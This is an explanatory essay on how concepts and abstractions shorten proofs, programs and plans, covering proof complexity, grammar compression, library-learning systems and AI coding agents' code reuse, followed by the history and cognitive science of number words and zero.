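Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, use the pigeonhole principle to show how much longer proofs can get without cuts. If someone puts n + 1 balls into n boxes, some box holds at least two. When logicians write this out for each n using only yes-or-no variables ("ball 3 is in box 5"), the shortest proof grows polynomially with n if cuts are allowed and exponentially if they are not.

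In first-order logic, avoiding cuts can lengthen a proof much more. Suppose that 0 is "reachable" and that whenever x is reachable, so is x + 1. We want to prove that some large number N is reachable. Pudlak shows that a proof without cuts must use the second assumption at least N times, once for each number below N. If the proof skipped the step from 41 to 42, "reachable" could mean "at most 41", and everything the proof relied on would be true while its conclusion was false.

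The short proof uses a concept that the theorem doesn't mention. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) presents a version that runs roughly as follows. A number x is a good exponent if adding 2^x to any reachable number gives a reachable number. Then 0 is a good exponent, because adding 2^0 means adding 1. If x is a good exponent, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) means adding 2^x twice. And if x is a good exponent, 2^x is reachable, because 0 is reachable and adding 2^x to it gives 2^x.

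Good exponents satisfy the same two rules as reachable numbers, so the trick works again. A number x is a second-level good exponent if adding 2^x to a good exponent always gives a good exponent, and each higher level is defined from the one below it in the same way. At the fifth level, 0 qualifies, so 2^0 = 1 qualifies at the fourth, 2^1 = 2 at the third, 2^2 = 4 at the second and 2^4 = 16 at the first, which makes 2^16 = 65,536 reachable. Adding a sixth level makes 2^65,536 reachable, a number with 19,729 digits.

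If the formulas are written carefully, the length of this proof grows only polynomially with the number of levels, whereas N grows as a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^...)), with another 2 for every level. So no tower of fixed height can bound how much longer proofs can become when their lemmas are removed. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov first proved results of this kind, and Buss showed that the height of the tower can come within a constant of the depth of the lemmas, meaning how deeply their statements nest one condition inside another. Here too, the saving comes from nested concepts, but it also requires general lemmas about them.

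Logicians can also reverse the process. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that takes a proof without cuts, looks for regularities in the values the proof uses, and constructs lemmas that account for them. The method can shorten a proof exponentially, and it works on the output of automated theorem provers.

### Boolos's curious inference

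Sometimes even lemmas are not enough, and a short proof needs a new kind of object. The philosopher George Boolos published an example in 1987, which Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, sets out in full. It has five premises about the positive whole numbers:

1. f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has a property D.
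5. If x has D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. Almost anyone can see that this follows, since every positive whole number has D and f(5, 5) is one of them. But f grows quickly. The first premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2^x, and f(3, x) a tower of x twos. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is even larger. Boolos estimated that any first-order derivation needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is far more than anyone could write down.

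A proof in second-order logic, which can also make claims about all sets of objects, takes less than a page. It depends on one main definition, which Ketland gives in a later message to users of the proof assistant Isabelle. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next one. N is the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof shows that applying f to members of N always gives a member of N, so f(5, 5) is in N. The things with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) must have D, and the proof establishes this without calculating f(5, 5).

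Kurt Gödel had pointed out in 1936 that, for any computable function, moving to a higher-order logic shortens infinitely many proofs by more than that function. Boolos concluded that people can't be working through a first-order derivation in their heads, since they see at once that his inference is valid.

Ketland adds some everyday cases. If 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house, by the pigeonhole principle. Someone who has the concept of number can prove this in a few lines, but Ketland estimates that a direct first-order proof, with no numbers or sets, would probably take more than 100 million symbols. Even the statement that Cambridge University Library has at least a million books would be about 10 kilometres long if printed without numbers. Ketland's own automated theorem prover took 21 minutes on the pigeonhole principle with n = 7.

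Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) found that automated provers working with Isabelle could do the whole proof of Boolos's inference, but only after people had suggested one or two suitable definitions.

### What does not compress

No set of definitions could make mathematics as a whole short, because there are too many true statements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. Joining three theorems in pairs with "and" gives nine statements, if order and repetition count. Joining those in pairs gives 81, then 6,561, and after five rounds about 1.85 × 10^15. All of them are provable, but they are uninteresting.

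Other true statements seem to have no short proofs. An example is the statement that a given long, random formula in yes-or-no variables is false for every combination of answers. Aksenov and colleagues argue that proving this usually amounts to trying every combination, and that no definitions can shorten the search unless P = NP, which would mean, roughly, that any puzzle with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. But the argument needs stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. By a theorem that Pudlak attributes to Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, some proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all such always-false formulas exactly when NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists also think that NP ≠ coNP, but this would guarantee only that some of these formulas lack short proofs, not that typical ones do.

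Definitions also miss some kinds of order. A short program can print the digits of π, but they have no known repeating parts to name. Someone looking only for reusable pieces would mistake the digits for noise.

Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that an AI system exploring mathematics could rank its new theorems and concepts by how much they shorten other proofs. Aksenov and colleagues propose the ratio of expanded to written length as one sign of interest, but a seven-symbol item in mathlib with an expansion of 10^48 is only an abbreviation that refers to something deep. Since a definition can have a huge expansion and still save nobody any work, a better measure is how much longer everything else would be without it. Aksenov and colleagues also consider the ratio of a proof's length to the length of the statement it proves, and they point out how to inflate it. For a suitable formal system,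 "there is no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols" takes only a line to write, even for some gigantic values of k, but its shortest proof within that system has a length of at least roughly the square root of k. Changing k gives endless statements that score extremely well, though few mathematicians would be interested in more than one of them.

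## How hard is it to search for a good abstraction?

It is easy to count what a proposed definition saves, but much harder to find the definition that saves the most. In the most general case, no method always finds it.

That case is the search for the shortest program that prints a given string. The length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and no program can compute it for every string. Suppose one could, and that its own length was far below some number of symbols, say a billion. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest program has more than a billion symbols. But that longer program would itself have far fewer than a billion symbols, which is a contradiction.

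### The smallest grammar

The problem becomes computable if we look only for repeated parts. Charikar, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2002), in *Approximating the Smallest Grammar*, studied lists of rules, called grammars, that rebuild a given text. For "a rose is a rose is a rose", the smallest grammar has three rules:

- A stands for "a rose".
- B stands for A followed by " is ".
- The whole text is BBA.

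The rules contain 6, 5 and 3 symbols, counting spaces, so the grammar has 14 symbols and the text has 26.

A program could find the smallest grammar for any text by trying every possible grammar, but the problem is NP-hard. If there were a fast method for solving it, there would also be one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method counts as fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists think that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

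Chen (2026) explains in *Exact Algorithms and Complexity of the Smallest Grammar Problem* that the hard part is choosing the concepts, which here are fragments of text. Useful fragments can overlap or contain one another, and each may be built from shorter fragments that also need choosing. Given the right fragments, a standard method quickly finds the best way to write the text with them. Chen proved that the problem stays NP-hard for strings with only two distinct symbols, and gave a method whose running time grows roughly as 1.87^n for a string of length n, which is about 10^27 steps when n is 100. Using a recent theorem from OpenAI, Chen also brought the worst case below exponential growth, but the time still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

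NP-hardness only concerns the worst inputs. Unless P = NP, every fast method fails to find the smallest grammar for some strings, but these may be strings that nobody wants to compress, since the proofs construct them by encoding another hard problem. For a string of length n whose smallest grammar has size g, Charikar and colleagues found a fast method whose grammar is at most roughly log(n/g) times as large as the smallest. Several popular methods do much worse on contrived strings, but grammar-based compressors still compete well with other kinds on real data. Worst-case results therefore rule out a fast method that always finds the best concepts, for people as well as machines, but they don't show how long it takes to find good ones in a particular subject.

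The smallest grammar may not be the most useful one either. According to *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (2026), even among grammars of nearly minimal size for the same string, the work needed to expand them can differ by more than any constant factor.

### Shortcuts for planning

Concepts can reduce computation as well as the number of symbols needed. Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, studied which reusable sequences of actions, called options, speed up planning most. Their planner calculates the value of each position by making repeated passes over a map. In a corridor, each pass extends the correct values one step further back from the exit, so 100 steps take 100 passes. Adding an option that leads from the midpoint straight to the exit cuts this to 51, because the correct values then also spread back from the midpoint.

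On a branching map, it is much less obvious where the options should go. Jinnai and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets the planner finish within a given number of passes. Their proof constructs maps on which choosing options amounts to solving the set-cover problem, where you are given overlapping groups of people and must pick the fewest groups that include everyone. If the outcome of every action is certain, a fast method can find a set at most about log n times as large as the smallest, where n is the size of the problem. If chance is involved, fast methods can guarantee little improvement over adding every candidate option.

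Even the approximate method takes longer than solving the original planning problem without options, so searching for options this way makes sense only if they can be reused on many later problems.

### Concepts that pay off late

Most practical methods add one concept at a time and keep it if it helps. This works fairly well for plain abbreviations of a fixed text, because if two new abbreviations together shorten the text, at least one of them shortens it alone. But a new concept can also change what a learner is able to find, and this benefit may appear only after other concepts build on it.

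Suppose a program controls a pen with ten basic moves. One notch of a castle wall takes four moves (up, across, down, across). A wall has four notches, and a rampart is four walls in a row, so drawing a rampart takes 64 moves. The program searches by trying every sequence of a given length, at a million sequences per second.

| Concepts in the library | Steps to draw a rampart | Sequences to try | Time |
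|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 10^64 | 3 × 10^50 years |
| Notch | 16 | 11^16, or about 4.6 × 10^16 | 1,500 years |
| Notch and wall | 4 | 12^4, or 20,736 | 0.02 seconds |

Adding the notch alone doesn't make the rampart feasible to find. It also slows down other searches, since eleven moves allow 77% more six-step sequences than ten do. A program that kept only concepts with an immediate benefit would discard the notch. But the notch makes the wall one of 14,641 four-step sequences, instead of one of 10^16 sixteen-step sequences, which would take more than 300 years to try.

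If someone also asks the program to draw a single wall, the notch is useful immediately, and the wall is then useful for drawing the rampart. So whoever chooses the tasks can make the concepts much easier to find. A learner who meets tasks one at a time must also guess what later tasks will need, which is the subject of *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026).

### DreamCoder

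In library learning, a program automatically searches for reusable parts that shorten its solutions to many tasks. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong et al., 2020) is an influential example. For each task, it receives a few examples, such as lists of numbers with their sorted versions, and has to write a program that fits them.

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three steps. It first tries to solve tasks with its current library, testing the most probable programs first. It then finds parts that its solutions share and adds the ones that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions. Finally, it trains a neural network to predict which parts of the library a new task needs, using both the real tasks and problems it generates by running random programs. New concepts make solutions shorter but give the search more choices at each step, as in the rampart example. The network partly offsets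 this by steering the search away from unlikely choices.

Shared parts can be hard to see, because two programs may do similar things in different ways. For example, DreamCoder's first programs for doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number were long and clumsy. Rewriting both in the right form exposed a common part, "apply some operation to every item", which programmers call "map". There were about 10^14 ways to rewrite the programs, but DreamCoder stored them compactly enough to search them in minutes.

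DreamCoder's work on lists shows how concepts can build on each other. It first learned to pick out the items that meet a condition, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. The sorting program makes five calls to its library, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in basic operations, the same program has 32 calls, and a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

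DreamCoder also improved at text editing, solving 3.7% of a set of problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each. Starting from arithmetic and basic operations on lists, it learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Versions that couldn't add to their library or had no neural network solved fewer new problems. This is good evidence that the learned concepts helped, but the researchers had chosen small sets of related tasks, usually 100 to 200 per set, which probably rewarded many of the intermediate steps.

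### Faster extraction with Stitch

DreamCoder's extraction step became too slow for large collections of programs. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced a faster tool called Stitch. One of their examples has three short programs that contain these expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

The part worth naming is 3 + α × β, where α and β can be any expression. Stitch builds such templates from the outside in, for example from "3 + something" to "3 + something × something". Filling in a "something" can't increase the number of places where the template fits, and the saving at each place can't exceed the length of the expression there. The total length of those expressions is therefore an upper limit on what any completed version of the template could save. If that limit is below the best saving found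 so far, Stitch drops the template and every template that would be built from it.

Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and found libraries of similar quality. It could process a few hundred programs in seconds or minutes. Stitch finds the best single part, rewrites all the programs with it, and starts again. This can miss the best library, which may not include the best first part. Stitch also compares programs as they are written, so on its own it can miss parts like "map" that appear only after rewriting. Bowers and colleagues showed that it can be combined with methods that do this rewriting.

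### Do systems use the libraries they learn?

Later systems used language models for much of the work. *VeriBase* (2026), a paper on libraries of theorems for checking software, describes several of these systems. In LILO, a language model helps write the programs, Stitch extracts the parts they share, and the system automatically documents those parts. LEGO-Prover and the more recent DreamProver collect lemmas for use in later proofs.

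Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether two such systems reused what they had learned. LEGO-Prover had collected more than 20,000 lemmas while working on competition-style mathematics problems. Only 1,233 of them were among the inputs to the final, successful attempts, and just one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which writes Python functions for mathematics problems, ended up with 15 functions and reused only two of them in correct solutions, three times in total across 3,201 questions. One of the two tested whether a number is prime, and the other whether it is a perfect square.

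Both systems were reported to be more accurate than their rivals, but reuse doesn't seem to have been the reason. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems, it solved only one fewer problem in a small test. TroVE did better on three of four subjects when it couldn't use its library and spent those attempts writing new solutions instead.

In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) repeated the LEGO-Prover test with newer models and this time found no lemma that appeared word for word in two successful proofs. LEGO-Prover often beat a simpler method given the same number of attempts, but each of its attempts used about 6 to 14 times as much compute. With equal compute, the simpler method did about as well or better.

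These results are strong evidence against the claimed explanation for LEGO-Prover's and TroVE's success. They are weaker evidence about what language models can do, because the models tested were much less capable than those of late 2026 and the problems may have had little in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that standard Python libraries already cover most of what TroVE's problems share.

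In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents, language models that write and edit software with some independence, to merge several separate programs into one shared library. Their method, Librarian, generates many candidate libraries and ranks them. It compressed the programs 1.6 to 2 times better than the agents did and made fewer errors. So language models in 2025 could find worthwhile shared parts, but a single agent's attempt still left a lot of room for improvement.

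### Abstraction in AI-written code

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 75 series of five programming tasks, in which each task could build on code from the earlier ones. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, each in two software environments. In the second task of a series, the agents reused on average 84% of the relevant functions they had written themselves, but in the fifth they reused 69%. By the fifth task, 51% of the series contained a function that repeated most of the logic of an existing one. The share of tests that the programs passed barely changed.

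The agents opened the code of nearly all their own functions, so they hadn't overlooked them. In a further test of one model, Qwen3.7-plus, reuse of its own functions rose from 30% to 68% when the instructions listed each function's name, inputs, outputs and purpose. Including the full code instead left reuse at 29%. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the increase. The result is still some evidence that names and short descriptions can be more useful than the full code.

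Part of the problem is that the benefits of shared code often come late. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs without knowing what would come next. One program first had to search Python files, and later files in five other languages. An agent that wrote rules specifically for Python passed the first stage just as well as one that left room for other languages, but had to rewrite far more later. Redundant code grew in 75.5% of the runs, and the agents' code was 2.3 times as redundant as the code in 473 public repositories, most of it presumably written by people. That comparison is rough because the repositories weren't solutions to the same problems. Instructions to write cleaner code made the code better at first but didn't slow its decline. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, the strongest in the study.

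Industry figures show a similar pattern. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reports on a GitClear and GitKraken study of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. The study found 81% more duplicated code, and less reuse, than before AI tools became common. But AI assisted with only about a quarter of the submissions, so other changes in how people write software may also have contributed. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells tools that measure code quality.

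Agents do better when designing a library is the whole task. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a list of what a library had to do and left the design to them. Other agents then used the libraries to write programs, which the researchers scored on correctness and simplicity. Programs using Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored 48.9, compared with 46.6 for programs using established libraries written by people and 34.4 for programs using no library. Agents passed about as many tests without a library, so the gain over using none came from simpler programs.

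In 11 of the 15 tasks, however, the agents largely reproduced the concepts of the established library. They had no internet access, so they had probably learned those designs in training. The agents that used the libraries also wrote more code than they needed to. In a sample of their imperfect solutions, the researchers traced 64% of the cases of excess code to library functions that were too rigid or too awkward to use, and only 14% to missing functions. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to sketch programs that would use its library before designing it, and to test the design with other agents, the resulting library shared fewer names with the established ones. Its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, just below that of the established libraries.

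## How did people come to have number words and zero?

Numbers are also a library of concepts, and people built it without knowing what later users would need. They started with two abilities that infants and many animals share: keeping track of up to about three objects exactly, and comparing larger groups roughly, with an error that grows in proportion to their size. An infant who sees three toys go into a box will keep searching until all three are out, but infants fail at this with four. Neither ability is enough to tell 17 from 18. The cognitive scientist Núñez (2017) argues that such abilities don't grow into arithmetic without a culture that develops it.

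### Tallies and body counts

One way to keep track of more than three things is to match them one to one with something else. A herder who cuts a notch for each goat that leaves the pen can check in the evening whether they are all back, without having a word for how many there are. The herder only needs to be able to pair goats with notches and to know that a leftover notch means a missing goat.

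Some prehistoric bones carry rows of marks that may be tallies. Courtenay, d'Errico and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying potential palaeolithic artificial memory systems via Spatial statistics*, examined nine such bones, between about 72,000 and 12,000 years old. Regular spacing is one clue that marks recorded something. Another is a change of tool partway along the row, which suggests that someone added marks over time. But a record need not be a count. The study also included two Australian message sticks, one giving the number of days' travel between two places and the other carrying an invitation.

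Counting on the body adds a fixed order. If people always touch the same fingers, then the wrist, then the elbow, any two counts that end at the elbow are equal, and the names of those body parts can become number words. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for 5 means "one hand" and the word for 20 means roughly "feet finished". Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, take this example as evidence that people reached large exact numbers by matching, not by refining their estimates. They add that many languages have number words only up to three or four, but none has a system of words for large approximate numbers.

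### Clay tokens and the first numerals

The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat gave the best-known account of how matching led to written numbers. In Schmandt-Besserat's *Tokens and Writing*, the story begins around 7500 BC with small clay objects from sites between Jordan and Iran. (That is an uncalibrated radiocarbon date, so the objects are really older.) She interprets them as counters for goods. A cone stood for a small measure of grain and an egg-shaped token for a jar of oil, so three jars took three egg-shaped tokens, and no token meant "three". The later steps came quickly:

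- **About 3300 BC.** Accountants sealed the tokens for unpaid debts inside hollow clay balls. They first pressed the tokens into the wet surface to show what was inside.
- **About 3200 BC.** Solid tablets with the same impressions replaced the balls.
- **About 3100 BC.** A scribe recorded 33 measures of oil with three round marks for the tens, three wedges for the ones, and a single sign for oil. The round marks and wedges had previously stood for large and small measures of grain.

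On this account, the last step separated how many from what, so the same numerals could count anything.

Other researchers dispute the early part of the story. *Reconsidering “Tokens”* draws on individual study of almost 3,000 Neolithic clay objects and on information from 56 further sites. It concludes that the objects had several uses, probably including simple counting, but finds no evidence that they belonged to a single system of symbols. Lieberman (1980), in *Of Clay Pebbles, Hollow Clay Balls, and Writing*, had already rejected the claim that tokens led to writing. The clay balls are stronger evidence of accounting, because researchers can compare the marks on the outside with the tokens inside, but the balls appeared some four thousand years after the first tokens.

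Peter Damerow, a historian of science, doubted that even the first written numerals stood for abstract numbers. In early tablets, a round mark was worth ten wedges when scribes counted jars or sheep, six when they measured grain, and eighteen when they measured fields. Four wedges plus four wedges therefore made eight wedges when scribes counted sheep, but one round mark and two wedges when they measured grain. The cognitive archaeologist Karenleigh Overmann argues instead that numbers were abstract from the start, and that people changed the materials they used to work with them, from fingers and notches to tokens and written signs. The two disagree partly about what "abstract" means. But if Damerow read the tablets correctly, scribes had to learn different sums for different goods and couldn't assume that a sum for sheep also held for grain.

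### Place notation and zero

By about 2000 BC, Mesopotamian scribes were calculating with a single system in which a sign's value depended on its position. For example, they wrote 1,434, which is 23 × 60 + 54, as 23 followed by 54 (Dehaene, Sablé-Meyer and Ciccione, 2025, *Origins of numbers*). Signs for one and ten were enough to write numbers of any size, and one multiplication table worked for ones, sixties and everything above. The system required scribes to use one base for all calculations, whatever units they had measured in.

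Babylonian place-value notation also made some numbers ambiguous. A wedge followed by another wedge could mean 60 + 1, or 3,600 + 1 with nothing in the sixties place. Scribes sometimes left a gap, and by about 300 BC they had a sign to mark the empty place. The sign made numbers easier to read, but it worked more like punctuation than like a number, and no known Babylonian text gives rules for adding or multiplying with it.

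The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero in 628 CE. A number minus itself is zero, a number plus zero is unchanged, and any number times zero is zero. Together with his rules for negative numbers, these gave every subtraction an answer. They also required a different idea of number, since zero and negative numbers don't correspond to marks on a tally. Later mathematicians still had to revise the concept, dropping his rule that zero divided by zero is zero.

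Historians are not certain when people in India first wrote zero. In 2017 the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford dated three leaves of the Bakhshali manuscript, a mathematical text that uses a dot for zero, to three different periods, the earliest in the third or fourth century CE and the latest in the ninth or tenth. Several historians of mathematics objected that the leaves belong to one work, which can't be older than its youngest leaf. Maya scribes independently developed a zero for their calendar by the fourth century CE.

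### How much practical need explains

One way to explain a concept is to ask what people would lack without it. Queloz (2021), in *Ideas that work*, describes how philosophers do this for concepts older than any record. They imagine a small community without the concept and work out why its members might invent it. Edward Craig did this for the concept of knowledge. Someone who wants to know whether the berries across the mountain are ripe has to rely on other people, and so needs a way to pick out good informants. On Craig's account, people meet this need by saying that someone "knows". Bernard Williams extended the account to explain why people value truth. If members of the community were accurate and honest only when it suited them, nobody could rely on the information they shared, so the community needs members who value accuracy and honesty for their own sake.

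These communities are fictional, but there is some historical evidence about how number systems arose. O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi (2021), in *The cultural origins of symbolic number*, argue that economic and social goals drove people to build them. They also point out that some groups have no number system and that other groups' systems vary a great deal, which would be surprising if biology fixed number concepts.

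Practical need explains well why temple accountants wanted numerals, but it doesn't explain well why zero came so late. Officials had kept written accounts for more than 3,500 years before Brahmagupta. They could manage without zero as a number because a person who owes nothing needs no entry. Even when people need a concept, the need only gives them a reason to look for it and to keep it once someone has found it.

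### Matching without number words: the Pirahã

Some languages have few or no exact number words, so researchers can test what their speakers can do without them. The best-known case is the Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, tested seven Pirahã, although most of his data came from four men. In several tasks, he laid out up to ten objects and asked participants to put down the same number of batteries. When they matched a line of batteries with a parallel line, they were right about 75% of the time even for the largest numbers. They did much worse when his line pointed away from them or when he hid the objects after a second. Their answers were close to correct on average, but for numbers above three they varied by about 15% of the target, much like those of college students who estimate without counting. Gordon called this a "rare and perhaps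 unique case for strong linguistic determinism", the view that a language can prevent its speakers from having certain thoughts.

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, first checked what the Pirahã words mean. When they put down spools of thread one at a time, six speakers used *hói* only for a single spool, which suggested it meant "one". But when they removed spools from a set of ten, four speakers used *hói* for as many as six spools. The word therefore probably means something like "few", and the language seems to have no word for exactly one.

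They then asked 14 speakers to match lines of spools with balloons. The speakers got 54 of 56 trials right with parallel lines, but only 24 of 56 when the line of spools pointed away from them and 24 of 56 when a folder hid the spools. When the researchers dropped the spools into a cup one by one, nine speakers got 12 of 36 right. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a "cognitive technology" that lets people remember an exact quantity and compare it across time and place, but that the words don't create the idea of an exact quantity. They acknowledged that a person can match parallel lines by putting one balloon beside each spool, without any idea of the total.

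Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later repeated three of these tasks with 14 speakers from another village. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (Everett 2013) reports that the speakers got 24 of 56 trials right on each of the two harder tasks, but only 32 of 56 with parallel lines. Everett suggests that the speakers in the 2008 study did better with parallel lines because Madora had earlier taught newly coined number words in their village. This is possible but not very convincing, because number words should help most when people have to remember a quantity, and the villages did equally well on the tasks that required this.

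*The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, from the MIT laboratory behind the 2008 study, raises a different problem with Gordon's results. His participants may have thought a rough match was good enough. Their accurate average answers don't rule this out, since people who aim for a rough match are also about right on average. So it remains unclear how reliably Pirahã speakers can match parallel lines. But all three studies found that they lose track of exact quantities above three when they can't pair the objects off.

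### Number words without counting

*Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) compared 55 speakers of Mundurukú, another language of the Brazilian Amazon, with 10 French speakers. Mundurukú has words for one to five, but its speakers use the words for three, four and five loosely. Speakers shown five dots said the word for five only 28% of the time, and they also used it for six to nine dots.

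The Mundurukú speakers were good at rough comparisons. Every group, including young children, chose the larger of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots at least 70% of the time. They were also about as accurate as the French speakers at judging whether two clouds together had more dots than a third. They had much more trouble with exact subtraction, in which they saw up to eight dots, saw some of them taken away, and pointed to a picture of the number left, which was zero, one or two. They were nearly always right when they started with fewer than four dots. With eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. Pica and colleagues concluded that having names for numbers may not be enough, and that the missing element may be a counting routine, in which people pair each object with the next word in a fixed list.

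Comparisons between cultures can't easily separate the effect of counting from the effects of other differences, such as schooling and the use of money. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, therefore studied 30 adults from one group, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Half could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20, and half could count past 40. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words*, the better counters made no mistakes matching parallel lines of pebbles, while the others were right on 70% of the trials with more than five pebbles. With lines at right angles, the weaker counters began to fail between 7 and 11 pebbles and the better ones after 28. People's limits were at or below the highest number they could count to.

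Pitt and colleagues consider this "unambiguous evidence" that language makes large exact number concepts possible. The right-angle task doesn't show this on its own, because people who had the concept but no means of keeping track would fail at the same point. *Current Perspectives on Cognitive Diversity* (2016) mentions that American students also do worse when researchers prevent them from counting, though they presumably still have the concept of number. The errors with parallel lines are stronger evidence, because participants didn't have to remember anything in that task.

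The disagreement is easier to settle if we distinguish two concepts. People can probably grasp that two groups match exactly without having number words. Thinking about exactly seventeen things when they are out of sight seems to require a counting system or some substitute, such as a notched stick. The system can be small and need not be learned in school. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that Awetý, a Brazilian language, has twenty number words, although an earlier description had reported five or ten. Twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve Portuguese speakers on non-verbal tasks with numbers up to twenty.

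### How children learn to count

Children in communities that count have a different problem from the people who first made tallies, because they get the list of words before they know what it is for. Researchers follow their progress by asking them for, say, two toy fish from a pile. Carey and Barner describe the usual stages for middle-class American children:

1. Soon after they turn two, they can recite the numbers to about ten but don't know what the words mean.
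2. They learn what "one" means, months later "two", and then "three" and sometimes "four". A child who knows only "one" and "two" will hand over two fish correctly but guess when asked for five.
3. At three and a half to four, they start to count out any number on their list.
4. At about five and a half, they show that they understand that every number has a next one, so the numbers never end.

The psychologist Susan Carey calls her explanation of how children learn number words "bootstrapping". Children attach the first few words to groups small enough to keep in mind, so "two" might apply to any group that matches a remembered pair of fingers. This can't work for "seven", because nobody can keep track of seven objects at once. But children already know the list of number words by heart, and they eventually notice that each step along the list goes with adding one object to the group. Extending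 this pattern gives every later word a meaning.

More recent evidence suggests that the insight comes gradually. About half of the children who have just learned to count out sets still don't know that adding one object to four makes five. In another experiment, children shared 15 sweets equally among three recipients and counted one share. Most five-year-olds could then say how many the others had, but four-year-olds could not. Understanding also seems to depend on practice with counting more than on age. In *Procedures and principles of number* (2020), a study of the Tsimane', the highest number people could count to predicted their grasp of the principles behind counting better than age or schooling did.

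Carey and Barner report an experiment that counts against the rival view that children learn number words by linking them to rough impressions of size. Sixty young children who could count learned to pick the picture with "ten" animals from a particular pair, such as 10 and 20. When new pictures showed the same numbers of different animals in new arrangements, the children did no better than chance, although they could easily see which group was larger.

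### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept, by bootstrapping or in any other way:

1. To learn a concept, a person has to guess what falls under it and test the guess against examples.
2. To make the right guess, the person must already be able to think what it says. A child who guesses that "five" means one more than four must already have the concepts "four" and "one more".
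3. So the person already had the concept, or the parts to build it from, and has learned only which word goes with it.

Fodor concluded that all basic concepts must be innate, though experience may be needed to trigger them. The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues argued against Carey that a child who knows what "one", "two" and "three" mean could also extend the pattern to numbers that start again after ten, as the hours on a clock start again after twelve. Like Goodman's "grue", such numbers fit everything the child has seen, so something else must make the child prefer the ordinary numbers.

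Carey and Barner answer that there is no evidence of innate knowledge of whole numbers. Innate knowledge also wouldn't explain why children take years to learn to count or why they go through these particular stages. They cite a computer model that built whole numbers from sets, simple logic, a memorised list of words and examples of words paired with quantities. But the model doesn't refute Fodor, because its starting concepts were rich enough to define the numbers.

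The model does show that Fodor's conclusion matters less than it first appears. DreamCoder's basic operations were enough to define sorting, but it needed intermediate concepts to find a sorting program in a reasonable time. Similarly, a child may be born with everything needed to define "seven" and still be unable to think about seven things. If "innate" covers every concept that someone could define from what they start with, they still have to do nearly all the work of finding those concepts.

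Dehaene and colleagues disagree with Carey and Barner about what the starting concepts are. They propose that people combine "one", addition and multiplication in an inner language, so that ten might be two groups of five, and that once a combination has its own name, people can use it to build larger numbers. On this view, people can reach 20 without going through 19. The evidence is still limited, but Tsimane' adults who sold goods at prices in multiples of five pesos found it easier to add five than to add one. And when children aged four to six learned "gobi" as a new word for three, they immediately understood "two gobi" as six.

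A child in a community that counts takes three or four years to go from reciting a few number words to understanding that the numbers never end. Some 3,700 years passed between the first written numerals and Brahmagupta's rules for zero, and tallies may be tens of thousands of years older. Many communities had little use for large numbers, and a good idea could die with the person who had it, so these gaps don't show how long people spent searching. But children also have a great advantage, because they learn a finished list in the right order from adults who use it every day and correct their mistakes, whereas the people who made the list had no way of knowing that there was one to find.

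## Why did scientific concepts such as temperature and energy take centuries?

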